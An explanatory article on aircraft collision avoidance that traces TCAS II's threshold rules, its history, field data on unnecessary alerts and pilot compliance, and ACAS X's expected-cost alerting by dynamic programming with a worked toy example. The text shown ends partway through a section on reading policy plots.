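# ACAS X and alerting by expected cost: what its tuning against unnecessary alerts offers as a model for learned systems

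## How TCAS II warns pilots and why its rules were hard to change

An airborne collision avoidance system is equipment on board an aircraft that tracks nearby traffic and gives the pilots an instruction for steering clear when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Large airliners everywhere must carry one. For three decades that has meant TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works by a long list of hand-written rules. ACAS X is the family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded as its successor. It replaces most of those rules with a table of expected costs, and its designers adjusted the costs until the system prevented collisions without pestering pilots in encounters that were safe anyway. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, suggest that the experience of certifying it could help regulators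 with decision systems that contain neural networks. (One of them, Mykel Kochenderfer, was among its original designers.)

Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection. The *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, lists only providence after it. Airspace design and flight planning come first. For example, eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Air traffic controllers then give instructions to keep aircraft apart, and pilots look out of the window. TCAS II matters only when all of this has failed, usually in the final minute before two aircraft would meet.

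In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Around the same time, John Morrell of the Bendix company proposed measuring danger by the time left before two aircraft meet instead of the distance between them. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, manufacturers built prototype collision avoidance systems that worked well in staged encounters. According to the FAA's 2011 booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1*, the FAA and the airlines rejected them because in ordinary service they would have produced a high rate of unnecessary alarms around busy airports, and crews would have stopped believing them. A collision over San Diego in 1978 led the FAA to develop TCAS, and Congress made it compulsory after another collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

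### What the pilots hear

TCAS II sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their range, altitude and bearing from the replies. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. The system is independent of air traffic control by design, so it does not account for the altitude to which a controller has cleared an aircraft or what the pilots intend to do next.

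TCAS II issues two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory (TA) draws attention to nearby traffic without telling the pilot to manoeuvre. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic", the other aircraft turns yellow or amber on the display, and the crew look for it and get ready in case they need to manoeuvre. Most TAs lead to nothing further. A resolution advisory (RA) is a cockpit instruction to climb, descend, level off or limit vertical speed to avoid another aircraft. Pilots must follow an RA even when it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

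RAs in TCAS II are always vertical. Airliners manoeuvre better up and down than sideways, and the system's estimate of bearing, which can occasionally be more than 30° out, is too poor to support turns. EUROCONTROL lists the advisories for version 7.1, the current one, and they come down to these:

| Advisory | Announcement | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb / do not descend | "Monitor vertical speed" | Stays out of the forbidden range; no change needed |
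| Limit climb or descent to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 ft/min | "Monitor vertical speed" | Keeps within the limit; no change needed |
| Level off | "Level off, level off" | Brings vertical speed to zero |
| Climb / descend | "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend" | Climbs or descends at 1,500 ft/min or more |
| Crossing climb / descend | "Climb, crossing climb" (or the same for a descent) | Same, passing through the other aircraft's altitude |
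| Maintain vertical speed | "Maintain vertical speed, maintain" | Keeps up a climb or descent already above 1,500 ft/min |
| Increase climb / descent | "Increase climb" or "Increase descent", spoken twice | Goes to 2,500 ft/min; never a first RA |
| Reversal | "Climb, climb NOW" or "Descend, descend NOW" | Changes direction; never a first RA |

The logic re-evaluates an RA every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse it until the voice announces "Clear of conflict". When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. If both units select the same direction at the same instant, the one with the higher transponder address switches to the other direction.

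Engineers measure the benefit of TCAS by counting near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally of each other. Katz and colleagues estimate that an NMAC has less than a one in ten chance of being a real collision, but NMACs are convenient because a simulator can count them while treating each aircraft as a point. The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, so lower is safer. If a set of simulated encounters produces 200 NMACs without TCAS and 20 with it, the risk ratio is 0.1.

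Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it and about 62 when both do and both crews respond (risk ratios of roughly 0.125 and 0.016). The FAA's safety studies found fewer than a tenth as many near mid-air collisions (NMACs) with TCAS as without. They also found that TCAS II causes a few NMACs. The risk ratio measures only the net change, so it can be low even when TCAS causes some NMACs.

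### How the rules pick an advisory

At the heart of TCAS II is a projection in a straight line. The logic divides the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed, which gives an approximate time to closest approach, known as tau. It does the same vertically to get the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. An alert normally requires both times to fall below a threshold, and the threshold grows with altitude. For RAs, the FAA's values run from 15 s near the ground to 35 s at cruising height:

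| Own altitude (ft) | TA threshold (s) | RA threshold (s) | Vertical separation an RA must achieve (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 700 |

Below 1,000 ft above the ground TCAS II issues no RAs at all.

When one aircraft slowly overtakes another, the closing speed is so low that the calculated time to closest approach stays long even as the gap shrinks to almost nothing. TCAS II therefore also uses a fixed range threshold, between 0.2 and 1.1 nautical miles for RAs, and a fixed altitude threshold of 600 to 800 ft for aircraft that converge slowly in altitude. A separate filter withholds the RA when the aircraft are projected to pass far enough apart horizontally.

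*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the logic chooses a direction and a strength once an RA is due. The logic projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a five-second delay for the pilot to react and then accelerating at 0.25 g, and takes the direction that leaves more vertical distance at closest approach. According to FAA training slides from 2024, if both directions would achieve the required separation, it prefers the one that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude. It then projects the advisories available in that direction and issues the weakest one that achieves the separation in the last column of the table.

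In an invented encounter, one aircraft flies level at 15,000 ft while another approaches head-on from below, climbing at 1,200 ft/min. The closing speed is 720 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles per second. At a range of 9 nautical miles, the time to closest approach is 45 s. The climbing aircraft is passing 14,150 ft and would reach the other's altitude in 42.5 s. Neither time exceeds the 45 s limit for this altitude band, so the climbing aircraft's crew hear "Traffic, traffic". Fifteen seconds later, the range is 6 nautical miles and the aircraft is at 14,450 ft. The time to closest approach is now 30 s, and the time to reach the other's altitude is 27.5 s. If the climbing aircraft continued in a straight line, it would pass 50 ft above the other, and TCAS issues an RA.

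During the five-second delay the aircraft climbs another 100 ft whatever the advisory. Climbing at 1,500 ft/min would then take it only about 175 ft above the other aircraft at closest approach, whereas descending at the same rate would leave it about 950 ft below, so TCAS selects the downward direction. Slowing the climb to 500 ft/min would leave only about 235 ft of separation. Levelling off leaves about 425 ft, just over the 400 ft required, so the crew hear "Level off, level off". A full descent would have more than doubled the separation, but it would also have taken the aircraft some 500 ft lower than necessary, possibly towards another aircraft.

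This calculation does not take into account where the climbing aircraft will level off. Suppose it is climbing at 2,400 ft/min and is cleared to level off at 14,000 ft, a comfortable 1,000 ft below the other aircraft. At 13,800 ft, its climb rate would take it to the other aircraft's altitude in 30 s, and unless the crew had already slowed the climb, they could get an RA 200 ft before levelling off.

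### Why small changes took years

Beyond the simple steps above, TCAS II has many heuristic rules and parameter settings. Some compensate for noisy sensors and for pilots who respond late or not at all, and others govern changes of advisory and encounters with several aircraft at once. They are coded as numerous if-then statements that interact. According to Katz and colleagues, changing one rule or parameter can therefore shift both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict, so even a small revision needs extensive analysis.

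Experience in service confirmed this. Before TCAS II entered service, radar studies indicated that 90% of RAs would need a vertical displacement of less than 300 ft. With version 6.04a, released in 1993 mainly to reduce nuisance alerts, the actual displacement was often much greater and disrupted controllers' work. The FAA gives this as a reason for version 7.0, approved in December 1997, which brought many changes to the logic, displays and pilot training.

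On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757, both carrying version 7.0, converged near Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS issued compatible RAs, a climb for the Tupolev and a descent for the Boeing. A controller who did not know about the RAs instructed the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and 71 people died in the collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues judge that reversing the Boeing's advisory to a climb would have prevented it. Version 7.0 could reverse an RA, but it failed to do so when two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 ft of each other, as can happen when both are descending. EUROCONTROL recorded eight more cases of this kind in European airspace over the following five years.

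The repair in version 7.1 detects when one aircraft is not following its RA and reverses the advisory of the one that is. It does so only if at least four seconds remain before closest approach, because a later reversal gives the pilot little chance to respond, and only if ten seconds have passed since the first RA, because an earlier reversal gives the pilot no time to comply with the first advisory. It also overrides the older rule that only the aircraft with the lower transponder address may start such a reversal. Without the override, the repair would have failed whenever the crew obeying TCAS was flying the aircraft with the higher address.

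The other main change in version 7.1 was to replace the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The version 7.0 wording was meant to make pilots reduce their rate of climb or descent, but some increased it instead. A EUROCONTROL project found 15 such responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. EUROCONTROL concedes that the new instruction sometimes demands a stronger reduction than the encounter needs, but accepts this because the instruction is unambiguous.

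The standard for version 7.1 was ready in June 2008, nearly six years after Überlingen, which is a long time for two corrections to known faults. European law required it on all large civil aircraft only from December 2015. TCAS II's rules account for only part of the delay, because any change to safety-critical equipment has to go through validation and standards committees, whatever principle the system is built on.

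### Denser traffic and a new start

Katz and colleagues estimate that worldwide jet flight hours grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025. The FAA had designed TCAS II for up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, the highest density then foreseen for the next 20 years. Its thresholds vary with altitude but not with traffic density or the procedures in use. As traffic grows, more aircraft therefore come within the time limits and trigger alerts without any danger of collision, especially in busy terminal areas where some pilots keep their own separation by eye. Lower thresholds would remove some of these alerts, but they would also shorten the warning when the danger is real, and the pilot's reaction already takes five seconds of that time.

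Kochenderfer and colleagues expected satellite navigation to let aircraft fly closer together, and they wrote that TCAS would then alert "too frequently to be useful". TCAS also excluded many smaller aircraft, because its advisories require climb rates of up to 2,500 ft/min.

The FAA has funded research on a replacement since 2009. In 2012 RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, recommended a new system with fewer unnecessary RAs, better safety, the ability to use the positions that aircraft broadcast from satellite navigation, and room to adapt to new kinds of aircraft. The programme has since grown into a family:

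- ACAS Xa is the general-purpose successor to TCAS II for large aircraft, and the European Union (2025) accepts it as an alternative to version 7.1.
- ACAS Xo is an optional extension of Xa for particular operations, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where Xa might produce many nuisance alerts.
- ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and adds horizontal advisories to the vertical ones.
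- ACAS sXu is for small unmanned aircraft, with a wingspan under 50 ft.
- ACAS Xr is for helicopters; in April 2025 EUROCONTROL expected its standard to be complete by that autumn.

An airline crew moving from TCAS II to ACAS Xa would notice little change in the instructions. Xa drops "Maintain vertical speed" and the limits of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 ft/min, and keeps the other vertical advisories almost unchanged. Its designers set out instead to change which encounters produce an alert, and when.

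## What makes a collision alert unnecessary

Before designers can change which encounters produce an alert, they have to decide which alerts are unnecessary. Pilots complain of "nuisance" alerts, but the word covers several problems with different remedies.

A false alert comes from bad tracking. The other aircraft is not where TCAS places it, or is not on a converging path, for example because its transponder's reply arrived garbled. The remedy is better surveillance. EUROCONTROL, in *TCAS II performance in European TMAs* (2009), discarded false alerts before counting the rest. A TMA, or terminal control area, is the controlled airspace around one or more major airports.

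An unnecessary alert can occur even when the tracking is perfect. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation standards, uses the term for an RA that TCAS issues "in accordance with its technical specifications" although "there was not or would not have been a risk of collision". *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011), a study of US alerts, quotes this definition. Because the logic has worked as designed, preventing these alerts requires changing either the logic or the traffic procedures that trigger it.

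Other alerts are unwelcome but necessary, because they come in the kind of encounter TCAS exists for. In one encounter that EUROCONTROL describes, an aircraft broke off its landing and crossed the path of another that had just taken off from a perpendicular runway. TCAS issued RAs 14 seconds before closest approach. One crew had to level off and then descend while the other kept climbing, so each aircraft passed through the other's altitude. EUROCONTROL calls this kind of resolution particularly stressful for crews. Both crews complied, and the aircraft passed 300 ft apart vertically and 0.2 nautical miles apart horizontally.

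In practice, false and unnecessary alerts overlap. Olszta and Olson found that most of the other aircraft in the US encounters they examined reported altitude only in steps of 100 ft. They suspect that this coarse signal accounts for some of the instructions to climb or descend that crews received in otherwise ordinary encounters.

### Comparing an alert with what would have happened

Under ICAO's definition, whether an alert was unnecessary depends on how the encounter would have gone without it, which nobody can observe once the crew has reacted. Radar records how far apart the aircraft passed, but that distance reflects the crew's response. A simulator can run the same encounter with and without the system.

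The definition also leaves open whether "risk" means the outcome or the probability of a collision at the time of the alert. Suppose two aircraft pass 500 ft apart and both pilots hold their altitude. Judged by the outcome, any alert was unnecessary. But 25 seconds earlier nobody could be sure that they would, and an alert might have been a sensible precaution.

In 1996 the engineer James Kuchar proposed evaluating alerting systems by plotting the probability of a successful alert, one that lets the pilots avoid the hazard, against the probability of an unnecessary one. In an invented example of 1,000 encounters, an airliner climbs towards traffic above it and has clearance to level off below that traffic. In 980 of them the crew level off as planned. In the other 20 they fail to, and without an alert an NMAC follows. The designers can make the alert come 35 seconds before closest approach,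 or wait until 20 seconds, when most crews have visibly begun to level off. They could also give the system the altitude at which the autopilot will level off, so that it alerts early only when that altitude looks wrong or the aircraft seems likely to overshoot it.

| Alert | Safe encounters with an alert | Dangerous encounters resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 35 s before closest approach | 980 of 980 (100%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
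| 20 s before closest approach | 280 of 980 (29%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| 35 s before, level-off altitude known | 30 of 980 (3%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

Each row gives one point on the plot, and the alert times between the first two rows trace a curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along that curve, so any reduction in unnecessary alerts also means fewer successful ones. The third row lies off the curve because better information removes unnecessary alerts without reducing successful ones. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003) describes a similar plot for software that detects computer break-ins, with the probability of detection on one axis and the probability of a false alarm on the other. Kuchar's measure is stricter than detection, since an alert two seconds before a collision would correctly detect the danger but come too late to prevent it.

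Even in the third row, 30 of the 50 alerts are unnecessary, because safe encounters far outnumber dangerous ones. Field studies usually report the share of alerts that occurred in safe or routine encounters. A high share is therefore weak evidence of poor logic unless we also know how many safe encounters passed without an alert.

### What sets TCAS off in the United States

In 2008 the FAA began collecting RAs through its ground radars. An aircraft's transponder reports an active RA each time a suitable radar interrogates the aircraft, about every 4.6 seconds. Olszta and Olson, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, analysed 36,689 RA encounters from 2008 and 2009 around Boston, Philadelphia, New York and Dallas and in Southern California. Their software sorted the encounters by whether each aircraft was level or levelling off, and by the vertical distance at closest approach. In 66% of the encounters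 the aircraft passed about 500 ft apart vertically, and in another 7% about 1,000 ft apart, both of which are standard separations in US airspace.

The 500 ft encounters mostly involve an airliner or business jet and a light aircraft. The airliner or jet flies under instrument flight rules (IFR), directed by controllers. The light aircraft flies under visual flight rules (VFR), and its pilot is responsible for seeing and avoiding other traffic. IFR aircraft cruise at whole thousands of feet and VFR aircraft 500 ft above them, so they routinely pass 500 ft apart. That is inside TCAS's vertical threshold, so TCAS is certain to alert if the two aircraft are also close enough horizontally.

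According to Olszta and Olson, TCAS's designers set the thresholds so that level aircraft 500 ft apart would get "Monitor vertical speed", which requires no manoeuvre. If the lower aircraft began to climb at 1,500 ft/min, it would come within 100 ft of the other's altitude in about 16 seconds, and the pilot's reaction takes five of those seconds. The alert warns the crew not to move towards the other aircraft and prepares them in case it moves towards them. In 90% of such encounters, TCAS issued only this preventive advisory. These alerts were unnecessary judging by the outcome, but someone who looks at the risk beforehand could reasonably want to keep them.

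It is also unsafe to assume that the aircraft are 500 ft apart. EUROCONTROL looked at 19 low-altitude encounters in which crews ignored an instruction to climb or descend. Assuming that the other aircraft was flying VFR, the usual 500 ft spacing had been lost in 80% of them, which the study attributes partly to poor altitude-keeping. TCAS reserves these stronger instructions for cases where the separation already looks inadequate, so the sample contains the worst encounters and is weak evidence about typical ones.

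Most of the 1,000 ft encounters are level-offs, in which one aircraft climbs or descends towards an altitude 1,000 ft from another's. TCAS does not take the level-off into account. Olszta and Olson found clusters of these alerts at navigation points near Los Angeles and Dallas, where arrival and departure routes cross. Above 18,000 ft, where all aircraft fly under IFR, level-offs account for 71% of RAs and the 500 ft encounters disappear.

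If the pilot was about to level off anyway, a "Level off" alert is unnecessary but causes little disruption, since the crew already intended to do it. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, treat level-off advisories as less disruptive for this reason. TCAS is also designed to confine the alert to the aircraft that is changing altitude. In 97% of the US encounters where both aircraft carried TCAS and the vertical distance was 1,000 ft, only the levelling aircraft got an RA.

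An unnecessary alert can disrupt other crews. In one European encounter, two aircraft circled in a holding pattern at 8,000 and 9,000 ft while a third climbed towards 7,000 ft, where it was due to level off. TCAS instructed the climbing aircraft to reduce its climb rate, and shortly afterwards instructed both of the aircraft above to climb. All three crews complied, so the two upper aircraft left their assigned altitudes in a busy stack even though nobody had made a mistake.

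On approaches to parallel runways, two aircraft fly side by side on purpose, often with each crew watching the other aircraft. An alert is unnecessary if both stay on their own approach paths. TCAS's measurements can't guarantee that they will, and if one turns towards the other there is very little time to react. Olszta and Olson estimate that these approaches produce about 16% of RAs in the airspace around the busiest US airports.

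Holland and colleagues divide the alerts that the monitoring programme recorded in US terminal areas by the procedure in use:

| Procedure | Share of TCAS alerts |
|---|---|
| Visual separation of 500 ft | 51% |
| Traffic pattern around an airport | 15% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 12% |
| Controlled separation of 1,000 ft | 6% |
| Other | 16% |

They write that more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations, and the first four rows add up to 84%. They cite Olszta and Olson for the 80% figure, but Olszta and Olson's own total is about three quarters. Parallel approaches probably explain most of the gap, because Olszta and Olson left them out of that total. Either way, the figure is a count of alerts by procedure and does not establish what would have happened without the alerts. For example, an alert still counts as occurring during normal operations if a pilot drifts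 off altitude during a visual separation.

In 85% of the 500 ft and 1,000 ft encounters, the RA required the crew only to keep their present vertical speed or reduce it. The other 15% required a climb or descent. Since these encounters account for 73% of all RAs, about 11% of the RAs in the data were both associated with standard separation and seriously disruptive. That is a much smaller problem than "three quarters of alerts are unnecessary" suggests. Olszta and Olson warn that anyone who wants to remove alerts at 500 ft or 1,000 ft must first work out the effect on safety.

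### Alert rates in Europe

Drozdowski (2021), in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, compiled resolution advisories (RAs) from 365 consecutive days of radar recordings made over busy airspace in western and central Europe before the COVID-19 pandemic. Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, gives the rate as 3.4 RAs a day, or one per 7,259 flight hours.

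EUROCONTROL's study of three terminal areas found a far higher rate, one RA per 540 to 1,900 flight hours, based on 191 RAs during the winter of 2007–08. Much of the difference is probably because the study covered only terminal areas. Two thirds of the RAs occurred below 5,000 ft, and aircraft typically spend less than half an hour in a terminal area on each arrival or departure, so a rate that includes cruising flight would be lower. The EUROCONTROL study may understate the rate for a whole year, because fewer light aircraft fly in winter.

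The US percentages are not a reliable guide to Europe. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) reports one close encounter per 61.3 flight hours in the United States and one per 431.5 hours in European studies, a sevenfold difference, although these are rates of encounters, not RAs. Holland and colleagues add that visual separation is rare outside the United States. It does occur, though. EUROCONTROL found a peak in miss distances at about 500 ft, mainly from light aircraft passing underneath terminal areas, and a smaller one at about 1,100 ft from level-offs.

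### Do needless alerts make pilots ignore the others?

The case for removing unnecessary alerts rests partly on the old worry that crews will stop believing the system. They certainly do not always obey it:

| Data | Alerts considered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| US terminal areas, 2008–2016, from a set of 80,955 encounters | First RA was a climb or descent; parallel approaches excluded | 62% responded (58% to climbs, 69% to descents) |
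| European airspace, 1,176 RAs | First RAs, 8 s after the alert | 10% ignored or did the opposite; 27% for climbs and descents |
| Three European terminal areas, 2007–08, 46 RAs | Climbs and descents | 59% complied |
| Survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries | All RAs, by pilots' own account | About 11% not followed |

Stroeve summarises the first two data sets and the survey. The second data set comes from Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), who conclude in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* that crews often do not fly RAs correctly. Some crews ignored the advisory, and in 31% of cases the crew adjusted their vertical speed in the right direction but too little or too slowly.

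The figures are closer than they look. The survey's 11% and the European 10% include RAs that require less than a climb or descent, and a pilot who was already levelling off complies with "Level off" without changing anything. The low response rates are for climbs and descents, which require leaving the planned path. The 2009 study is small, and its figures of 38% for climbs and 50% for descents cannot average to its overall 59%. They fit that total if they are the shares of crews who did not comply.

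EUROCONTROL states in that study that pilots come to regard frequent alerts as nuisances and then ignore them, but it did not test this. Two findings are consistent with the claim. US business jets, which fly more at low altitude among light aircraft than major airlines do, received 38% of the 500 ft alerts, while major airlines received 26%. In EUROCONTROL's data, the crews who ignored instructions to climb or descend mostly flew business jets on charter. But the two findings come from different continents, and business jets also differ from airliners in training, airspace and how often the other aircraft is in plain view.

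Airline pilots in Europe get so few RAs that simple alert fatigue seems unlikely. At one RA per 7,259 flight hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years. This roughly matches the survey, in which 36.5% of pilots reported at least one RA in the previous five years. Pilots could still lose confidence because of the more common TAs, colleagues' stories, or a route that repeatedly produces the same alert.

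In the survey, the most common reason pilots gave for not following an RA, at 45%, was that they had the other aircraft in sight or were already avoiding it. Another 15% said that the RA ended before they could respond, and 11% cited closeness to the ground. The first reason suggests that many pilots judge each alert individually rather than having lost faith in alerts generally. A statistical model of US responses is consistent with this. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)*, report that the two strongest influences on whether crews respond are whether the RA reverses the aircraft's present vertical direction and whether the aircraft is on a parallel approach. On a parallel approach, the crew can often see the other aircraft and expect it to be close. The model's overall response rate is 56%. It probably uses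 the same US data as the 62% figure, in which case the parallel approaches account for the difference.

Pilots who decide that an alert is unnecessary can be wrong. EUROCONTROL judged that all 19 of the climb and descent instructions that crews ignored were needed to resolve a potential collision risk. None of the other aircraft carried TCAS, so no coordinated manoeuvre could make up for the missing response. In about half of these encounters, the aircraft passed with less than the 300 ft of vertical separation that TCAS aims for at the heights involved. In one, a business jet received a climb instruction when it and a light aircraft were 0.4 nautical miles apart and 150 ft apart in altitude. Its pilot descended slightly instead, for reasons nobody established, and the two aircraft passed 0.2 nautical miles apart with 60 ft of vertical separation.

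To find out whether needless alerts make pilots disobey alerts, researchers would have to follow the same pilots over time and compare those who received many needless alerts with those who received few. Records from the US monitoring programme can't be used this way, because Lincoln Laboratory removes the aircraft's address and the day of the month from each one to protect pilots' privacy.

How much needless alerts reduce crews' compliance would affect where designers should set the threshold. In the invented example, the early alert resolves 18 of the 20 dangerous encounters if every crew responds, but only about 11 if 62% respond. The later alert resolves 14 with full compliance. Alerting later would then be safer if needless alerts were the whole reason for the poor response, but more dangerous if they had nothing to do with it.

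## Choosing alerts by expected cost

In TCAS II, the tradeoff between unnecessary alerts and prevented collisions is spread across dozens of thresholds and special cases, so nobody can read it off directly. Researchers at Lincoln Laboratory proposed stating it explicitly. The designers assign a cost to an NMAC and a much lower cost to an alert, and they use probabilities to describe how aircraft and pilots behave in the last half minute or so before two aircraft meet. A computer then finds the action with the lowest expected cost in every situation, weighting the cost of each possible outcome by its probability. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) tested the idea on a simplified encounter, and *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) removed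 many of the simplifications. Both reports describe simulated research versions that predate the first flight test, which the FAA planned for 2013.

### States, actions and costs

The framework is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions over time made up of states, actions, the probabilities of the next state, and costs. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Anything from the past that still matters therefore has to be part of the state. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos use five variables:

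| Variable | Values in the table |
|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the two aircraft | Every 100 ft from −1,000 to 1,000 ft |
| Own vertical rate | Every 250 ft/min from −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | The same |
| Time until loss of horizontal separation (τ) | Every second from 0 to 40 s |
| Previous advisory and the pilot's response to it | 23 values |

The last variable is needed because of the Markov assumption. Whether the aircraft starts to descend in the next second depends on how long ago the alert sounded, so the state includes a countdown. It starts at "descend, four seconds to go", then goes to three, and so on until the pilot acts.

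Once a second, the system can stay silent or issue an advisory to climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min. While an advisory is in force, it can keep it, end it, reverse it or raise the required rate to 2,500 ft/min. The set of actions excludes preventive advisories such as "do not climb", whose usefulness TCAS developers were debating at the time.

The 2010 version could not change an advisory once it had issued one. It alerted in 13.1% of 500,000 simulated encounters based on US radar data, compared with 51.1% for TCAS II, but its risk ratio was 0.136, compared with 0.055. In one failure, it told the crew to descend past a climbing aircraft, which then levelled off in their path. In the same encounter, TCAS strengthened its descent instruction and the aircraft passed safely. The 2010 version was also handicapped because it ignored horizontal motion and sensor errors and used a cost per alert ten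 times higher than the researchers did a year later.

When a pilot is not following an advisory, the model gives the aircraft a random vertical acceleration each second, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 ft/s², about a tenth of gravity. A typical draw changes the vertical rate by 180 ft/min. Successive draws partly cancel, so ten of them typically change it by about 570 ft/min. An aircraft that is level now will probably be nearly level in two seconds, but this is much less certain in twenty. The model contains no clearances, so a climbing aircraft levels off 1,000 ft below another only if its random accelerations happen to produce that.

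The 2011 report sets these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

The negative cost is a small reward for not alerting, which leads the system to end an advisory after the danger has passed. Only the ratios between the costs affect its decisions. With these costs, an alert is worth issuing if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than about one percentage point compared with staying silent for another second and then deciding again. The researchers say they chose the values "somewhat arbitrarily", and the ACAS X team needed several rounds of simulation to find better ones.

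### Working backwards from the last second

The best action now depends on what the system will do a second from now, which depends on what it will do the second after that. Dynamic programming gets round this by starting at the end, when no decisions remain, and working backwards:

Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, a is an action and k is the number of seconds left. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, such as 0.01 for a first alert. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the state will be s′ one second later. Jₖ₋₁(s′) is the lowest expected cost from s′ with k − 1 seconds left, which the computer has already calculated. The sum Σ runs over all possible next states, and minₐ takes the lowest total over all actions. The calculation starts from J₀, which is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 ft vertically when horizontal separation is lost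 and 0 otherwise. The quantity in brackets is the expected cost of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The logic table stores this quantity for every state and action.

A toy case small enough to solve by hand illustrates the method. Let h be the height of the equipped aircraft above the other one, in whole units. Without an alert, h changes by −1, 0 or +1 at each time step with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A climb alert stays in force to the end, and at each time step it raises h by 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A descend alert works the same way but lowers h. Ending at h = 0 is a collision and costs 1, and issuing an alert has a one-time cost of c.

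Take c = 0.1 and start with one step left. At h = 0, silence leaves the aircraft at the same altitude half of the time, so its expected cost is 0.5. A climb fails a quarter of the time, so the expected cost of an alert is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. At h = 1, silence has an expected cost of 0.25, while a climb alert costs 0.1 because a climb from there cannot end at 0. By symmetry, the same holds for a descent at h = −1. Alerting has the lower expected cost in all three positions, so J₁ is 0.35 at h = 0, 0.1 at h = ±1, and 0 further out.

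If the system stays silent at h = 0 with two steps left, h remains 0 half of the time and becomes ±1 the other half. The expected cost of silence is therefore 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.225, assuming the system alerts at the next step if alerting then has the lower expected cost. An alert issued now ends in a collision only if the climb fails twice, which has probability 1/16, so its expected cost is 0.1 + 0.0625 = 0.1625, which is again lower.

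The table gives the same calculation for up to three steps and for a second price, c = 0.3:

| Steps left | h | Silence (c = 0.1) | Alert (c = 0.1) | Best | Silence (c = 0.3) | Alert (c = 0.3) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Alert | 0.5 | 0.55 | Silence |
| 1 | ±1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | Alert | 0.25 | 0.3 | Silence |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.1625 | Alert | 0.375 | 0.3625 | Alert |
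| 2 | ±1 | 0.1375 | 0.1 | Alert | 0.25 | 0.3 | Silence |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1313 | 0.1156 | Alert | 0.3063 | 0.3156 | Silence |
| 3 | ±1 | 0.0969 | 0.1 | Silence | 0.2313 | 0.3 | Silence |

When the aircraft are two or more steps apart in altitude, not alerting always has the lower expected cost. With c = 0.1, the system alerts at h = −1, 0 and 1 when one or two steps remain, only at h = 0 when three or four remain, and never earlier. With c = 0.3, it alerts only at h = 0 with two steps remaining.

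The real calculation has the same form, but with 8.7 million states instead of a handful. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues in 2012, the model has more possible paths than there are particles in the universe. The method never lists them, because the calculation for each second uses only the results for the second after it. The 2011 version took less than a minute on one processor.

### Reading the policy plots

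A table of several hundred megabytes is too large to judge by reading its numbers, so the researchers plot slices of it. They fix the two vertical rates and the advisory state, put time to go on one axis and relative altitude on the other, and colour each point by the action with the lowest expected cost. When both aircraft are level, the system advises a climb in one region of the plot, a descent in a matching region, and nothing in the area around them. Three features of these plots look odd at first.

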